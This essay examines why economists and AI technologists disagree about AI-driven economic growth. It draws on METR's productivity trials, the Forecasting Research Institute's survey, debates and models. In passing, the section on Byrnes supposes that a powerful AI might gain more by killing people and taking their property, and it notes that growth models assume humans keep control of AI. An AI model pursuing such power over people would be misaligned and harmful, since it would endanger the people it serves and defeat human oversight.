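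But the law gives the cost only for a given amount of production, so a forecaster still has to guess how much people will build. World solar capacity grew about eighteenfold in the 2010s, helped by German subsidies that had started the boom and by Chinese factories that kept it going. With that growth and the 20% rate, the formula gives a cost of 39 in 2020. That is much closer to the actual cost of 20 than the average projection of 77, but even the technologists' rule predicted too small a fall. The law also doesn't work for everything. Nuclear power stations have often become more expensive as countries built more of them.

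The fall in solar costs is the best precedent for trusting technologists' trends over economists' caution, but it concerns the price of one product. Solar provided about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a 15% annual fall in its cost has had no visible effect on world economic growth. Trends in AI may predict its capabilities and costs just as reliably, but how much economic growth will follow is a separate forecast, which the solar record doesn't test.

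### A forecast that both professions got wrong

Economists and technologists sometimes make nearly the same forecast and are both wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial they ran for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

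Becker and colleagues described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The programmers made forecasts too. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers were:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
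| Measured | 119 |

The two groups of experts made forecasts one minute apart, and both were wrong by almost an hour. Earlier experiments had found large gains, including the 56% speed-up that Aghion and Bunel used in their growth forecast. The programmers in that experiment were building a small web server from scratch. The programmers in METR's trial knew their projects so well that AI had less to add, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code, with many unwritten rules. These programmers accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

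The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or to later AI. The trial is stronger evidence that forecasts and self-reports can be wrong, since even after finishing, the programmers still believed AI had saved them time.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it, so the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also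 made it harder to keep people. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. They may be using AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as making attractive but unnecessary charts. Looking back, they also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, claimed the smallest gains of any group.

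A pilot experiment from November gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people who refuse to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large improvement between two models on one task, but the experiment can't show how much either model helps because no group worked without AI.

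METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, whereas the programmers in 2025 were slower on projects where much of what mattered wasn't written down.

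## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

The economists and machine-learning experts in METR's programming trial made almost the same forecast. They disagree far more about economic growth, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* quotes Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ more over the future pace of AI progress than over how much AI affects the economy now, how quickly it will spread, or how easily its work can replace what people do.

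Some of the best-known forecasts fit this explanation. Acemoglu forecasts 0.07 points a year assuming AI of modest ability, while Korinek and Suh forecast 18% assuming machines can do everything. Their forecasts might be much closer if they assumed equally capable AI.

Other cases suggest that the disagreement is about economics. Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI could do most human tasks, yet Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. Moll and Imas share most of technologists' hopes for AI but reject their growth forecasts. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey attributes the split largely to economists' belief in weak links, which is a belief about how production works.

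These people have all taken public positions, so they may not be typical of either profession. Finding out what more ordinary economists and AI staff think requires asking them about AI and about the economy separately.

### A survey that asks both questions

Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 at policy organisations. The survey took about eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best written reasoning.

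Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people |
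| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance software engineer | Cuts years of research to months or days | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counted only if AI was at least as cheap and reliable at it as people are, whether or not anyone had put it to use yet. The scenarios therefore describe what AI can do and leave open how widely it is used. Respondents forecast growth once with all their uncertainty about AI included, then made a conditional forecast for each scenario, assuming it had come true. Comparing the two kinds of forecast shows whether someone expects slow growth because they doubt AI will become that capable or because they doubt that capable AI would raise growth much.

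| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–2029 | The same if progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–2049 | The same if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians.

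The first column fits poorly with Cunningham's view, because the economists and the AI experts had almost the same expectations of AI. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The middle half of their estimates ranged from about 7 to 20%, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 5 to 20%.

The groups differ most about growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. Even then, the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is much closer to the economists' 3.5% than to the double-digit rates that Amodei and Aschenbrenner have in mind. In that scenario, AI would have been better than people at most mental and physical work for nearly twenty years, yet the median economist expects the American economy to grow more slowly than it did from 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged 4.1%. Still, the extra point of growth would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in the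 economists' main forecast.

Hanson's diagnosis implied that economists who assume very capable AI will forecast fast growth, as Korinek does. But when the economists in the survey made a similar assumption, their median growth forecast was 3.5%. That is well below the growth in some economists' models, such as the March version of Jones and Tonetti's fast run, where it reaches nearly 10% by 2040.

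In their written answers, economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

The surveyed economists also expect AI to spread slowly. AI assisted with roughly 3% of American working hours in 2024. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects that share to reach 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. So even when AI can outperform every paralegal and customer service agent at the same cost, people would still work about three quarters of their hours without it in 2030. Such slow adoption explains much of the 3.3% growth forecast. Technologists would object most strongly to this expectation, because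 they expect a capable AI to do much of its own installation.

A minority expected much faster growth. The respondents with the highest forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs that outweigh every drag on growth. A few questioned whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure by then, because the economy might have spread into space or the United States might no longer exist.

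### Splitting up the uncertainty

Karger and Kuusela's team also tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Economists had given a low, a middle and a high forecast of growth, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The team fitted a bell curve to each economist's answers and worked out what that economist must expect if progress is not rapid. They then pooled the curves and divided the total variance into four parts.

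| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

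For 2030, about 84% of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than disagreement between them. In the remainder, disagreement about AI's economic effects is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about AI's progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* concludes that economists differ mainly about economics, and presents this as evidence against Cunningham.

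Two pairs of imaginary economists can show why the figure is only 0.3%. The first pair disagree about AI, with one giving rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Both expect growth of 2.3% without it and 3.3% with it. Their overall forecasts are 2.37% and 2.5%, so an almost threefold difference in probability changes the forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. The second pair agree about AI, but one expects growth of 2% whatever happens and the other expects 3%, so their forecasts differ by a full percentage point.

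Disagreement about AI therefore looks unimportant in this survey partly because its respondents think AI will have little effect on growth. If every economist instead expected 15% growth under rapid progress, the first pair would be about 1.7 points apart with the same odds. Variance rises with the square of the effect, so the variance behind the 0.3% would become roughly 170 times as large. Disagreement about AI's progress would then be about three times as important as the economists' present disagreement about its effects.

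So the result applies to people who expect modest effects, as most of this sample do. Cunningham's explanation could easily be right about people who all think that AI able to replace workers would cause explosive growth, because they would mostly be arguing about when such AI will arrive.

Economists disagree more about work than about growth. For the share of adults who will have or seek a job in 2050, disagreement within scenarios makes up 40% of the variance, twice the figure for GDP. In the median forecast, this share falls from about 62% to 55% if progress is rapid. Judging by the difference between their forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios, economists attribute more than half of that fall to AI.

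### How the two disagreements multiply

An average growth forecast has the form

average growth = chance of slow × growth if slow + chance of moderate × growth if moderate + chance of rapid × growth if rapid

The economists' median growth rates for 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. With their average odds, the formula gives

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

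which matches their overall forecast. The next three rows of the table change the odds, the growth rate under rapid progress, or both. The new values are hypothetical and roughly represent a technologist's beliefs.

| Beliefs | Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' answers | 39%, 47%, 14% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Technologist's view of AI only | 10%, 30%, 60% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
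| Technologist's view of the economy only | 39%, 47%, 14% | 15% | 4.1% |
| Both | 10%, 30%, 60% | 15% | 10.0% |

The 15% is close to the growth rate in the extreme scenario from Korinek and his co-authors at Anthropic. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle puts that rate at 15.4% and compares it with the growth that took China from rural poverty to high technology within a quarter of a century. If anything, the comparison makes the scenario seem too plausible, because China averaged only about 10% a year in its fastest decades.

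Adopting the technologist's view of AI adds 0.5 points to the economists' growth forecast, and adopting the technologist's view of the economy adds 1.6. Adopting both adds 7.5, which is 5.4 points more than the sum of the separate effects. The technologist's view of AI raises the chance of rapid progress by 46 percentage points, and the technologist's view of the economy raises growth in that scenario by 11.7 points. The extra 5.4 points are the product of these two changes (0.46 × 11.7).

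This makes it hard to say how much of the gap is about AI. If an economist adopts the technologist's view of AI first, the forecast moves by 0.5 points, and then by another 7.0 when the economist also accepts the technologist's economics, so economics accounts for 93% of the gap. If the economist accepts the economics first, the forecast moves by 1.6 points and then by 5.9, so AI accounts for 78%. Both calculations are correct, so Cunningham and the survey team could reach opposite conclusions about the same two forecasters, depending on which belief they changed first.

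The arithmetic also explains some of the frustration on both sides. A technologist might persuade an economist that superhuman AI is likely by 2030, only for the economist's growth forecast to rise from 2.5% to 3%. If the economist convinces the technologist that growth won't be explosive, the technologist's forecast falls from 10% to 3%, even if they still agree that superhuman AI is coming.

These sums weight and combine medians as if they were means, which generally doesn't work. If growth under rapid progress has a long upper tail, its mean is also higher than its median. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects 15% growth if it happens has an average forecast of 4.1%. But slow and moderate progress together have an 86% chance, so the same person's median forecast would be about 2.6%. That is nearly the same as the economists' median, so comparing medians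 wouldn't reveal that this person sees a small chance of explosive growth.

The economists' upper-end forecasts suggest that few of them believe this. The typical economist saw only a 10% chance that growth would average more than 4% in the late 2020s, or more than 5.5% if AI progress was rapid. But when the team combined the AI experts' forecasts for rapid progress, the chance of growth of 10% or more was at least 10%.

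The 10% growth rate in the last row of the table is a weighted average of two outcomes. People with those beliefs see a 60% chance of 15% growth and a 40% chance that growth continues at about 2.5%.

### Who answered, and what they imagined

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts. Of these, 147 (3%) completed the survey, and the team then removed 26 who didn't meet its criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, though the institute calls the economists "leading" in its summary. Those who answered were younger than those who didn't, more often European, and had published less in top journals. Giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience changed the growth forecasts only slightly to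 moderately, but this can't correct for differences the team didn't measure, such as interest in AI.

The sample of 27 people from AI companies is a bigger problem. The team picked them at random from research and engineering staff, so we can learn little from them about founders or the researchers who write essays on 30% growth. The pay also probably didn't persuade many people at the leading companies to give up a working day. Hardly any of the most optimistic technologists seem to have taken part, so we can't use the survey to determine whether they differ from economists mainly about AI or mainly about economics.

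Each scenario combines many abilities, so two economists can both imagine rapid progress while one pictures robots that rewire houses and the other pictures brilliant software and clumsy robots. If the first expects faster growth, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics, although it is partly about AI. The team acknowledges this but thinks the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

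A similar problem affects the variance calculation more. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it leaves out disagreement about which of the two will happen. That was the question about AI on which economists disagreed most. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%. Given that spread and the 0.6-point difference in growth between the two scenarios, about 2 of the 16 percentage points attributed to economics probably belong to AI. With those points moved, economics would still account for about six times as much of the disagreement as AI, down from more than fifty times.

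The dates also don't match. The "2030" growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. AI that reached superhuman ability only in 2030 could have had little effect on growth in the five years before. The forecasts for the late 2040s avoid this problem, but two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about AI in 2045, and the calculation attributes that disagreement to economics too.

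Respondents also saw a chart of past growth while they made their forecasts, and the team acknowledges that this may have pulled their answers towards history. Someone who has just seen decades of growth between 2 and 4% would need to be quite confident to forecast 15%. When pooling the fitted distributions, the team also treated any growth above 10% as 10%, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. This cap has little effect on the economists' forecasts, but some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, so it understates how much their forecasts add to the disagreement.

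The survey is still the best available evidence on ordinary members of both professions. The economists in it gave about the same odds of rapid AI progress as the AI staff did, and still expected little from it. Disbelief in AI is therefore unlikely to be the only reason economists forecast slow growth. The fifty-to-one ratio is much less reliable.

Expectations of AI have risen since the survey began. In February 2026, a separate panel run by the same institute gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. This is consistent with respondents seeing only a weak link between AI progress and growth. In METR's tests since then, the best models have had a time horizon of about a working week. Real freelance jobs are messier than those tests, but the slow scenario's standard for software already looks out of date.

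Economists have also become more vocal. In July 2026, Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists organised a statement on AI called "We Must Act Now". According to Axios, its first 200 or so signatories included 16 Nobel laureates as well as technologists such as Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. Signing it shows concern about AI's effects on the economy, which someone could have without expecting very rapid growth, for example if they expected 3.5% growth and a large fall in employment.

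### Evidence from podcasts

Podcast interviews, as well as surveys, show where people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into individual premises, which they sorted into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, including those of guests who had never spoken to each other.

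On employment, the two sides rarely disputed current facts and disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ on whether the gains will go to a few people and whether workers will find new jobs without government help. They also differ on whether a change that benefits people on average needs a policy response, which is a question of values that can't be settled with a growth model.

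Koçak and colleagues compared 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about jobs, and found that only 37% contradicted each other. In the other pairs, one person could consistently hold both views. For example, someone can think that AI will ruin many careers before it eventually creates good new jobs.

Speakers also left about a third of their causal premises unstated, but only about 5% of their forecasts. A listener would hear that AI will soon write all software, but often not hear why that should make the economy grow quickly or slowly, so an argument about economics could sound like one about AI.

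The podcast is limited evidence on the dispute over growth, because its guests talk more about jobs and human extinction than about GDP, and they are not a representative sample of either profession. A disagreement about forecasts can also be about either the technology or the economy, so these categories don't exactly match Cunningham's distinction. Still, the absence of disputes over present facts suggests that more data on what today's AI can do would settle less than people might hope.

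### Arguments that change few minds

If the two sides disagree about causes and forecasts, discussing them at length should help. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) looks at what happened when people tried. The author can be identified as Matt Clancy because he argued the sceptical side in the magazine's 2023 debate.

He describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The organisers then shared everyone's arguments. They also offered rewards for predicting the other group's answers accurately, because that would require understanding its best arguments.

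By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' was still 25%. The gap had grown from fivefold to about tenfold.

The tournament covered dozens of topics, so people may have been too busy to engage properly. The institute therefore followed it with an "adversarial collaboration" between 22 people with opposing views on AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them in a way their opponents accepted, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

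Neither exercise strictly compared economists with technologists. Superforecasters come from many backgrounds, and the collaboration was about the risks of AI more broadly, not just growth. The tournament paid participants for understanding the other side, so they had no financial reason to agree. Still, even with time, incentives and access to the best arguments, the participants ended about as far apart as they had begun.

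Clancy attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. People should change their beliefs in proportion to the strength of new evidence, so weak evidence should leave them roughly where they started. He admits that this explanation is partly circular if a strong argument just means one that changes minds, so he looks at the arguments themselves, beginning with Jones and Tonetti's model. Under some assumptions, the model's growth rate passes 20% and heads for infinity, while under others growth continues as usual. A reader who doesn't already know which assumptions are right learns little from the model about which future to expect.

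He thinks people's starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI. Someone who has spent a career studying American growth data has seen many inventions arrive without changing the 2% growth trend, while someone who has spent a career in computing has seen millionfold improvements. Both have good evidence for their instincts, but neither can convey it quickly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much starting points matter:

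new odds = old odds × strength of evidence

A strength of 2 means that the evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Suppose both groups in the tournament had seen such evidence and agreed on its strength. The superforecasters would have gone from 5% to 9.5%, and the AI experts from 25% to 40%. Both would have responded correctly, yet the difference between them would have widened from 20 percentage points to about 30. Evidence would need a strength of more than 6 to bring a superforecaster from 5% to the experts' original 25%, and an argument about the likely value of σ is far weaker than that.

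Starting beliefs explain well why nobody moved far, but they explain less well why the superforecasters halved their estimate. If the superforecasters halved their odds because of good arguments that everyone could see, the same arguments should have taken the AI experts from 25% to about 14%, but the experts didn't move at all. Either the two groups judged the same arguments differently, or the superforecasters moved closer to one another for social reasons. Starting beliefs therefore can't be the whole explanation unless they also affect which arguments people find persuasive.

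Clancy also adopts Cunningham's division into two camps, and says that technologists expect large effects "just as uniformly" as economists expect small ones. That is true of the published forecasts, but Karger and Kuusela found much larger differences within each group they surveyed than between groups. The median AI expert in their survey expected growth of 2.5%, so a career in computing evidently doesn't lead everyone to expect explosive growth.

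Clancy's own debate with Besiroglu is a small exception to the pattern he describes. Besiroglu ended it less certain than he began, though he had not adopted Clancy's view. Three years later, Clancy finds both sides still using the same arguments.

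## How professional habits and incentives widen the gap

The two sides' arguments have changed so little partly because of their starting beliefs and partly because of career incentives. An economist who publishes a careful, small estimate and a founder who raises money on a huge one can both do well for years before anyone knows who was right.

Some effects of these careers are visible in published work. Claims about why particular people believe what they do are mostly guesses.

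### What economists learn to trust

Economists like to say that it takes a model to beat a model. They expect someone who thinks Acemoglu's estimate is too low to produce another estimate with its own assumptions. This habit has benefits. Nordhaus could show why Forrester's model predicted collapse because Forrester had written down his equations. But weak assumptions can also survive criticism when the critic has no rival model. Coey's criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model may be right, but he built no alternative, so theirs are still the only growth figures in that exchange.

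In a conversation with Brynjolfsson at his Stanford seminar in October 2025, reported by Alma Mater, Besiroglu said that economists prefer simple models based on data they can observe, so they treat abilities that AI has not yet shown as too speculative to build on. He said they also tend to study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads, and pay less attention to entirely new abilities.

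Whatever his reasons, Acemoglu based his calculation on Hulten's theorem, which works for small improvements, and on experiments with the AI of 2023. Waiting to see what a technology can do is a reasonable habit. In 1965 Simon forecast abilities that machines had not shown, and economists who waited to see them were right for decades. But waiting is riskier when the technology improves quickly, because a study can be out of date before a journal publishes it.

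Worry about their reputations may also keep economists quiet. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a METR researcher who used to work in academic economics, urges economists to speak up even if colleagues think they are cranks. The blogger claims to know tenured professors at top departments who privately agree with Cunningham that the profession should treat AI as urgently as it would a world war or Covid. If many economists hide such views, the profession will seem more sceptical to each of them than it is.

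That is an anecdote. The survey by Karger and his co-authors suggests instead that the average economist already accepts something close to Cunningham's premise, but doesn't expect it to change growth very much. His premise is that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will outperform people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. The economists surveyed gave a similar scenario a 14% chance by 2030.

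### Byrnes's case against economics training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that learning economics makes people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence. He used the term to mean a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remotely controlled robots that can found companies, do research and learn new skills by itself. He acknowledged that no such system existed yet.

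Byrnes blames the words "labour" and "capital" for part of the problem. AI isn't a person, so economists call it capital and think of something like an injection-moulding machine, which does nothing until a worker runs it. The AI he has in mind would find its own work.

Economists can answer that their models don't depend on these labels. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines do everything that workers do. Tyler Cowen, an economist whom Byrnes criticises, has described AI as partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. Byrnes's criticism is stronger when applied to economists' quick reactions and to models like Acemoglu's, in which AI can only make existing tasks cheaper.

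Byrnes also thinks economics courses teach students to expect markets to settle at a stable price. He argues that the market for his kind of AI could not settle, because two familiar patterns would apply to it at once. A larger population doesn't permanently lower wages, since there is always more work worth doing, and making more of a product lowers its cost. AI workers would therefore keep getting cheaper to build without earning less.

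One answer is that supply and demand can balance every day in a market that is growing explosively. Economists have models of such growth, including Jones and Tonetti's fast run. A better answer is that the pattern in wages has exceptions. English wages rose sharply after the Black Death, when far fewer workers shared the same land. If AI workers had to share scarce energy or minerals, each one might earn less as their numbers grew. What matters is how the cost of an AI worker and its earnings change each time the number of AI workers doubles:

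new payback time ÷ old payback time = (1 − fall in cost) ÷ (1 − fall in earnings)

Suppose each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, as it has for solar panels, and the payback time starts at one year. If earnings fall by 10% per doubling, the payback time drops to under four months after ten doublings. If earnings fall by 30% per doubling, it rises to nearly four years. Byrnes doesn't estimate either number, so his argument shows how explosive growth could happen but not how likely it is.

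He complains that economists treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing, although a cheap technology could transform daily life without raising GDP much. According to *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, some economists share this worry, including Diane Coyle and John Poquiz. But an AI that transformed most industries would greatly increase their output, which GDP would include. The complaint also doesn't help defend forecasts of 30% growth, since those are forecasts of GDP.

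Byrnes considers his point about conflict the most important. Economics courses teach that trade benefits both sides, but a group with enough power can sometimes gain more by killing people and taking their property. He says that people who know the history of colonialism will ask what a powerful AI would want, and that people stop asking this when they take economics classes.

Some economists have considered the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Charles Jones has written papers on it, and in June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible paths for American income, one of which ended in extinction. Most growth models assume that people stay in control of AI, including the models that predict explosive growth, so objecting to this assumption doesn't favour either side's growth forecast.

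Economists who read Byrnes's argument disagreed about it. One professor said it matched his experience with colleagues almost exactly. Another reader replied that most of academia doubts superintelligence will arrive within a decade, so economics can't be the cause of that doubt. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken.

The survey allows a rough test of how much economics training lowers growth forecasts, because most of the public has little such training. Assuming rapid AI progress, the public's median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 4.5%, compared with the economists' 3.5%. Even if training explained the whole difference, it would lower forecasts by only one percentage point.

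### Money and selection among technologists

People who build AI learn what the next model can do before anyone else, but they may know little about how a hospital decides to buy software. In Casselman's April 2026 New York Times article, *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale points out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have switched to computers. Videoconferencing existed for years before a pandemic forced companies to use it.

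Knowing about firms doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The economists who forecast the results of METR's programming trial overestimated the benefits of AI by as much as the machine-learning experts did. AI may also spread faster than electronic hospital records did. Casselman reports that nearly one in five American companies had used AI in the previous two weeks.

Technologists have a more obvious financial interest in large forecasts. A company that might replace most of the world's workers is worth far more to investors than one that sells a better spreadsheet. Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, wondered aloud at Stanford whether breakthroughs in simulated office work might persuade economists.

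But he and Erdil published their case for explosive growth in 2023, two years before Mechanize opened, so he may well have started the company because he believed the forecast. joelbkr also cites forecasters who expect a dramatic acceleration in AI within a few years, and says they include experts with no explicit financial incentive. Their forecasts are mainly about AI's abilities, so they are weaker evidence that money doesn't influence forecasts of growth.

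Executives who predict that AI will cause mass unemployment may be trying to sell it or may have another motive, and we can't tell which from the prediction alone. The prediction could put off the public. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But employers and investors may value a product that replaces workers, and one AI company put up a billboard in New York that read "Stop Hiring Humans".

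Economists also have financial ties to AI. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft fund the National Bureau of Economic Research's programme on the economics of AI. Korinek works at Anthropic, though he published his 18% scenario well before he joined. These ties are public, but there is no good evidence on how much they have influenced anyone's forecast.

People also choose their profession partly because of what they already believe. joelbkr observes that many of the most influential people working on the economics of AI, including Cunningham, Besiroglu and Aschenbrenner, have left academic economics or might otherwise have joined it.

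When economists who expect explosive growth move to AI companies, the views of university economists and AI researchers can grow further apart even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 10 of 100 university economists expect explosive growth, as do 10 of 20 researchers at AI companies. If five of the economists who expect it move to the companies, the share who expect it falls from 10% to about 5% at the universities and rises from 50% to 60% at the companies. Most people also then hear fewer objections to their views at work.

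Selection doesn't show that the believers are wrong, just as surgeons aren't wrong about surgery because mostly people who believe in it become surgeons. Selection also hasn't made everyone at AI companies expect explosive growth, since the median employee in the survey forecast growth of 2.5%.

### The forecasts that people hear

The most quoted predictions about jobs are far from the typical ones.

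| Source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months |
| Dario Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years |
| Vinod Khosla, technology investor | AI will replace 80% of jobs by 2030 |
| Median economist, if AI progress is rapid | Unemployment of 6% in 2030, with 59% of adults in the labour force |

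The last row is based on survey figures from a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger. In 2025, unemployment was about 4% and 62.6% of adults had or wanted a job. Combining the numbers, the share of adults with jobs would fall from about 60% to 55%, or by roughly one worker in thirteen. Khosla's figure is about ten times as large. The economists' figure also assumes AI progress that they think has only a 14% chance of happening.

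Prominent economists also disagree with one another about AI's effect on jobs, so a headline about what "economists" expect could reflect any of several views. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 of them how AI would affect the total number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Casselman's article shows how easily the extremes come to represent a group. It reports that AI insiders and economists gave fairly similar answers in the survey, but it opens with the "conventional wisdom" in Silicon Valley that AI will rapidly reshape the labour market. It later quotes Amodei, Khosla and Elon Musk, who has said that AI will make work optional. Readers probably remember Khosla's 80% better than a median of 2.5%.

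Journalists can also drop the caveats from forecasts when they repeat them. In Casselman's article, Amodei warns that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In The Philadelphia Inquirer a month later, he says that up to half "will" disappear.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two use records of what workers do with AI, while the others rely on expert judgments, ChatGPT's own ratings or job advertisements. The measures based on actual use give lower results. The five measures disagree most about the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation, so even careful optimists and pessimists can each find a respectable figure to support their view.

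### Economists and technologists in the same room

The two groups have had much more contact since 2025. That September, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and the Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal held a workshop at Stanford on "transformative AI". They asked economists to suspend disbelief and assume that something like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" already exists, with millions of AI systems that match the best human minds and work 10 to 100 times faster. Each economist worked out what this would mean for their own field, much as Hanson had recommended.

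Some of the sixteen resulting papers reach radical conclusions. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may fall to the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income may shrink towards zero. In other papers, even brilliant AI has slow effects. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption would limit innovation however intelligent AI became. In a paper by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, firms at first make little use of genius-level AI because managers have designed most work to avoid problems that need a genius.

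The workshop is good evidence that economists can reason about very capable AI when asked. It also shows that accepting the technologists' assumption doesn't settle the disagreement about the pace of change.

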